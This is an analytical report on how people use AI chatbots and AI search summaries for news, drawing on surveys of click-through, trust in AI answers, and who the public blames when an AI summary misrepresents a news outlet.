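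Far more people see AI answers in search results, whether or not they want them. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that 57 per cent of people had seen or engaged with one in the previous week. The figure comes from a survey of nine countries, including the UK, which Simon and two colleagues reported in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that in the United States, 59 per cent said they came across such summaries often or extremely often. Eddy notes that summaries may have become more common since 2025, people may notice them more, or both.

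| Survey | What people said | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, worldwide | Use chatbots for news weekly | 7% | 10% |
| Simon, six countries | Use AI for news | 6% | 9% |
| Haner, United States | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% | 15% |
| Eddy, United States | See AI summaries in search often or extremely often | 45% | 59% |

The last row does not measure news use, since someone who sees a summary every day may be looking up recipes. But *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, so many of them probably read some news in AI summaries without thinking of it as using AI.

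### Whether people open the sources

In 27 markets, the Reuters Institute asked people how often they clicked through to the original news source. Four per cent said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. This doesn't mean that chatbot users are the least likely to click. The percentages cover everyone in the survey, and only 9 per cent of people in those markets used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the share is:

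4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%

Both numbers are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 37 to 53 per cent. In Britain, 4 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and 1 per cent said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot. Because of rounding, that 1 per cent could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-fifths of those users.

Browsing records show much less clicking. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website, and people in Pew's panel clicked a cited source on 1 per cent of the Google pages that had a summary.

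Exaggeration probably explains some of the gap. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they do and tend to give answers that make them look good. But the survey counts people and the records count sessions, which could produce a large gap even if everyone told the truth. Suppose someone has 100 sessions with ChatGPT, ten of them about the news, and opens a source in five of those but in no others. That person can honestly report often clicking through to news sources, while the browsing record will show clicks in 5 per cent of sessions.

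Pew's 1 per cent figure isn't a direct check on the survey answers either, because it covers Google's summaries rather than chatbots. But the recorded clicks are what matter for a publisher's income, and there are few of them.

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews that researchers at Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative (GAIN) conducted with 20 people who use AI to find news. Some of them scanned the citations for names like CNN or the New York Times and took these as a sign that the answer was reliable, often without clicking. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said that participants had described trust as "a transitive property" that passed from CNN to the AI answer citing it. People who check answers this way would miss any error in which the source is real but the summary of it is wrong.

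People who click through to news from chatbots have somewhat different reasons from those who click from search or social media. Wanting more detail was the most common reason in all three groups, but 51 per cent of those coming from chatbots gave it, compared with 59 per cent from search and 60 per cent from social media. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about the source. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, which doesn't bring the publisher a visit.

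### Why people use answers they know to be imperfect

The Tow Center published the GAIN interviews on 26 February 2026, the day SPUR launched, in an article that also drew on interviews by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. Both groups of interviewees described a similar trade-off between accuracy and convenience. Hagar said the GAIN participants "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but found the convenience worth it for most purposes. All 20 of them preferred asking AI to going directly to a news publisher. People in both studies complained about the adverts, paywalls and clutter on publishers' sites, and liked being able to ask AI follow-up questions.

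Neither study can show how common these attitudes are. CNTI interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025 for *Action, Ease & Personalization*, and describes them as relatively early adopters. People who already use AI for news are likely to prefer it, which makes the agreement among all 20 of GAIN's participants less surprising.

Larger surveys support the point about convenience. When Simon and colleagues asked people why they use AI, 64 per cent said they got a faster and easier answer, and only 21 per cent said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding AI Overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with Google. People may value convenience more in a tool they have chosen than in a summary Google shows them.

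Chatbot users also trust news from AI much more than other people do. In the Digital News Report, 44 per cent of users said they trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else and 20 per cent overall. Simon reports that 72 per cent of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers. That question concerned answers people had chosen to ask for, and most people who distrust chatbots presumably never ask. High trust among users is therefore poor evidence that the answers are accurate.

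Haner reports that 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Since 35 per cent of adults ever get news this way, that is about a fifth of all adults. People can report only the errors they recognise, and some may be objecting to accurate statements they don't believe. Still, their answers are better evidence about readers' experience than answers to a question about a hypothetical mistake. The share of Americans getting news from chatbots rose in the same year, so noticing errors has evidently not put most people off.

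### Whom people blame for an error

The main evidence on blame is a survey of 2,000 people in the UK by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos. The BBC published it in October 2025, alongside the international audit of AI assistants by the EBU and BBC. The table combines the results that Ponsford reported with one from the audit's foreword.

| View | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that AI responses are accurate | 36% |
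| The government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even if AI caused the error | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |
| Would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors | 42% |

The share who hold the publisher responsible is 23 per cent when the wording also mentions the AI companies and the government, and 35 per cent on another wording. In a sample of 2,000, chance would usually move either figure by only about two points, so the wording must explain most of the difference. The 35 per cent "instinctively" agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. The lower figure is probably the better guide to whom people mainly blame, and the higher one to how many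 would blame the publisher at least partly.

Even 23 per cent is a lot of people to blame an organisation for something it didn't write. Their view makes some sense if they assume that the BBC supplied the summary or approved the use of its name, and a reader who sees only the answer can't easily tell that it did neither. The letter's point about transparency is strongest here, although the published results don't show whether people who understand how AI answers work are less likely to blame the publisher.

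The 42 per cent figure is about a hypothetical error. Respondents predicted that they would trust a news source less, but the figure doesn't show whether they would actually do so after reading a faulty summary. People are often poor at predicting their own reactions, and a question that links an error to a news source can suggest a connection they might not otherwise make. In real life, they would have to notice the error and remember which outlet the answer had cited, if it named one.

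The 42 per cent figure measures what people expect to do, but some of the publicity presented this as what they already do. The press release reprinted in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* says of the public that "when they see errors, they blame news providers as well as AI developers".

The same survey found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, "completely trust" AI to produce accurate summaries of information. The press release says only that they "trust" it, a weaker claim. Either version is hard to reconcile with the Digital News Report, in which only 6 per cent of people in the UK trusted AI answers, according to Press Gazette. But the BBC's question covered information of every kind, and people may trust AI to summarise a recipe or a long email but not the news.

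### Whether AI errors reduce trust in publishers

Other research suggests that people's trust in an AI answer depends on their trust in the publisher it cites. In July 2026 the publishers' trade body AOP released findings from an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reported that more than 90 per cent trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited. The figure was about 25 per cent for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10 per cent for one they completely distrusted.

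Reeves concludes that a trusted publisher's name makes people trust the whole answer more. The GAIN interviews also suggest this, but the survey found only a correlation. People who are generally trusting may trust both the newspaper and the chatbot, which would produce the same correlation. AOP also has an interest in showing that AI companies benefit from its members' names.

If Reeves is right, readers are more likely to believe a false statement when it appears beside the BBC's name, which is bad for them whether or not it harms the BBC. But readers who discover the error won't necessarily trust the BBC less. Someone who trusts the BBC and doubts the chatbot could just as reasonably conclude that the chatbot got it wrong.

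An experiment could test this by showing people accurate and inaccurate AI summaries that credit a real outlet, then measuring how much they trust the outlet. Some of the people shown an inaccurate summary would also need to learn of the error, since they are unlikely to change their opinion of the outlet over a mistake they don't notice. None of these surveys included such an experiment, and published ones are hard to find.

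Trust in news has fallen to 37 per cent, according to the Digital News Report 2026, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. It fell in 29 of the 48 markets. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, warned in 2025 that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". But the fall alone is little evidence that AI caused it, especially since nine in ten people don't use chatbots for news in a typical week.

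AI errors could help established publishers by giving people a reason to go to them. GAIN's participants used chatbots to get an overview of a subject but still relied on authoritative outlets for deeper research and for stories where a mistake would matter. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that most of its interviewees used at least a few news outlets as well as chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people said they verified AI answers, particularly on health and politics. Americans told Pew that they often use search engines to check whether a story is true.

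These findings are also self-reported, and some of the other survey responses are less encouraging for publishers. People who use AI for information told Simon and colleagues that they now use news sites less. They had cut back on search engines even more, although many of them would use one to check an answer.
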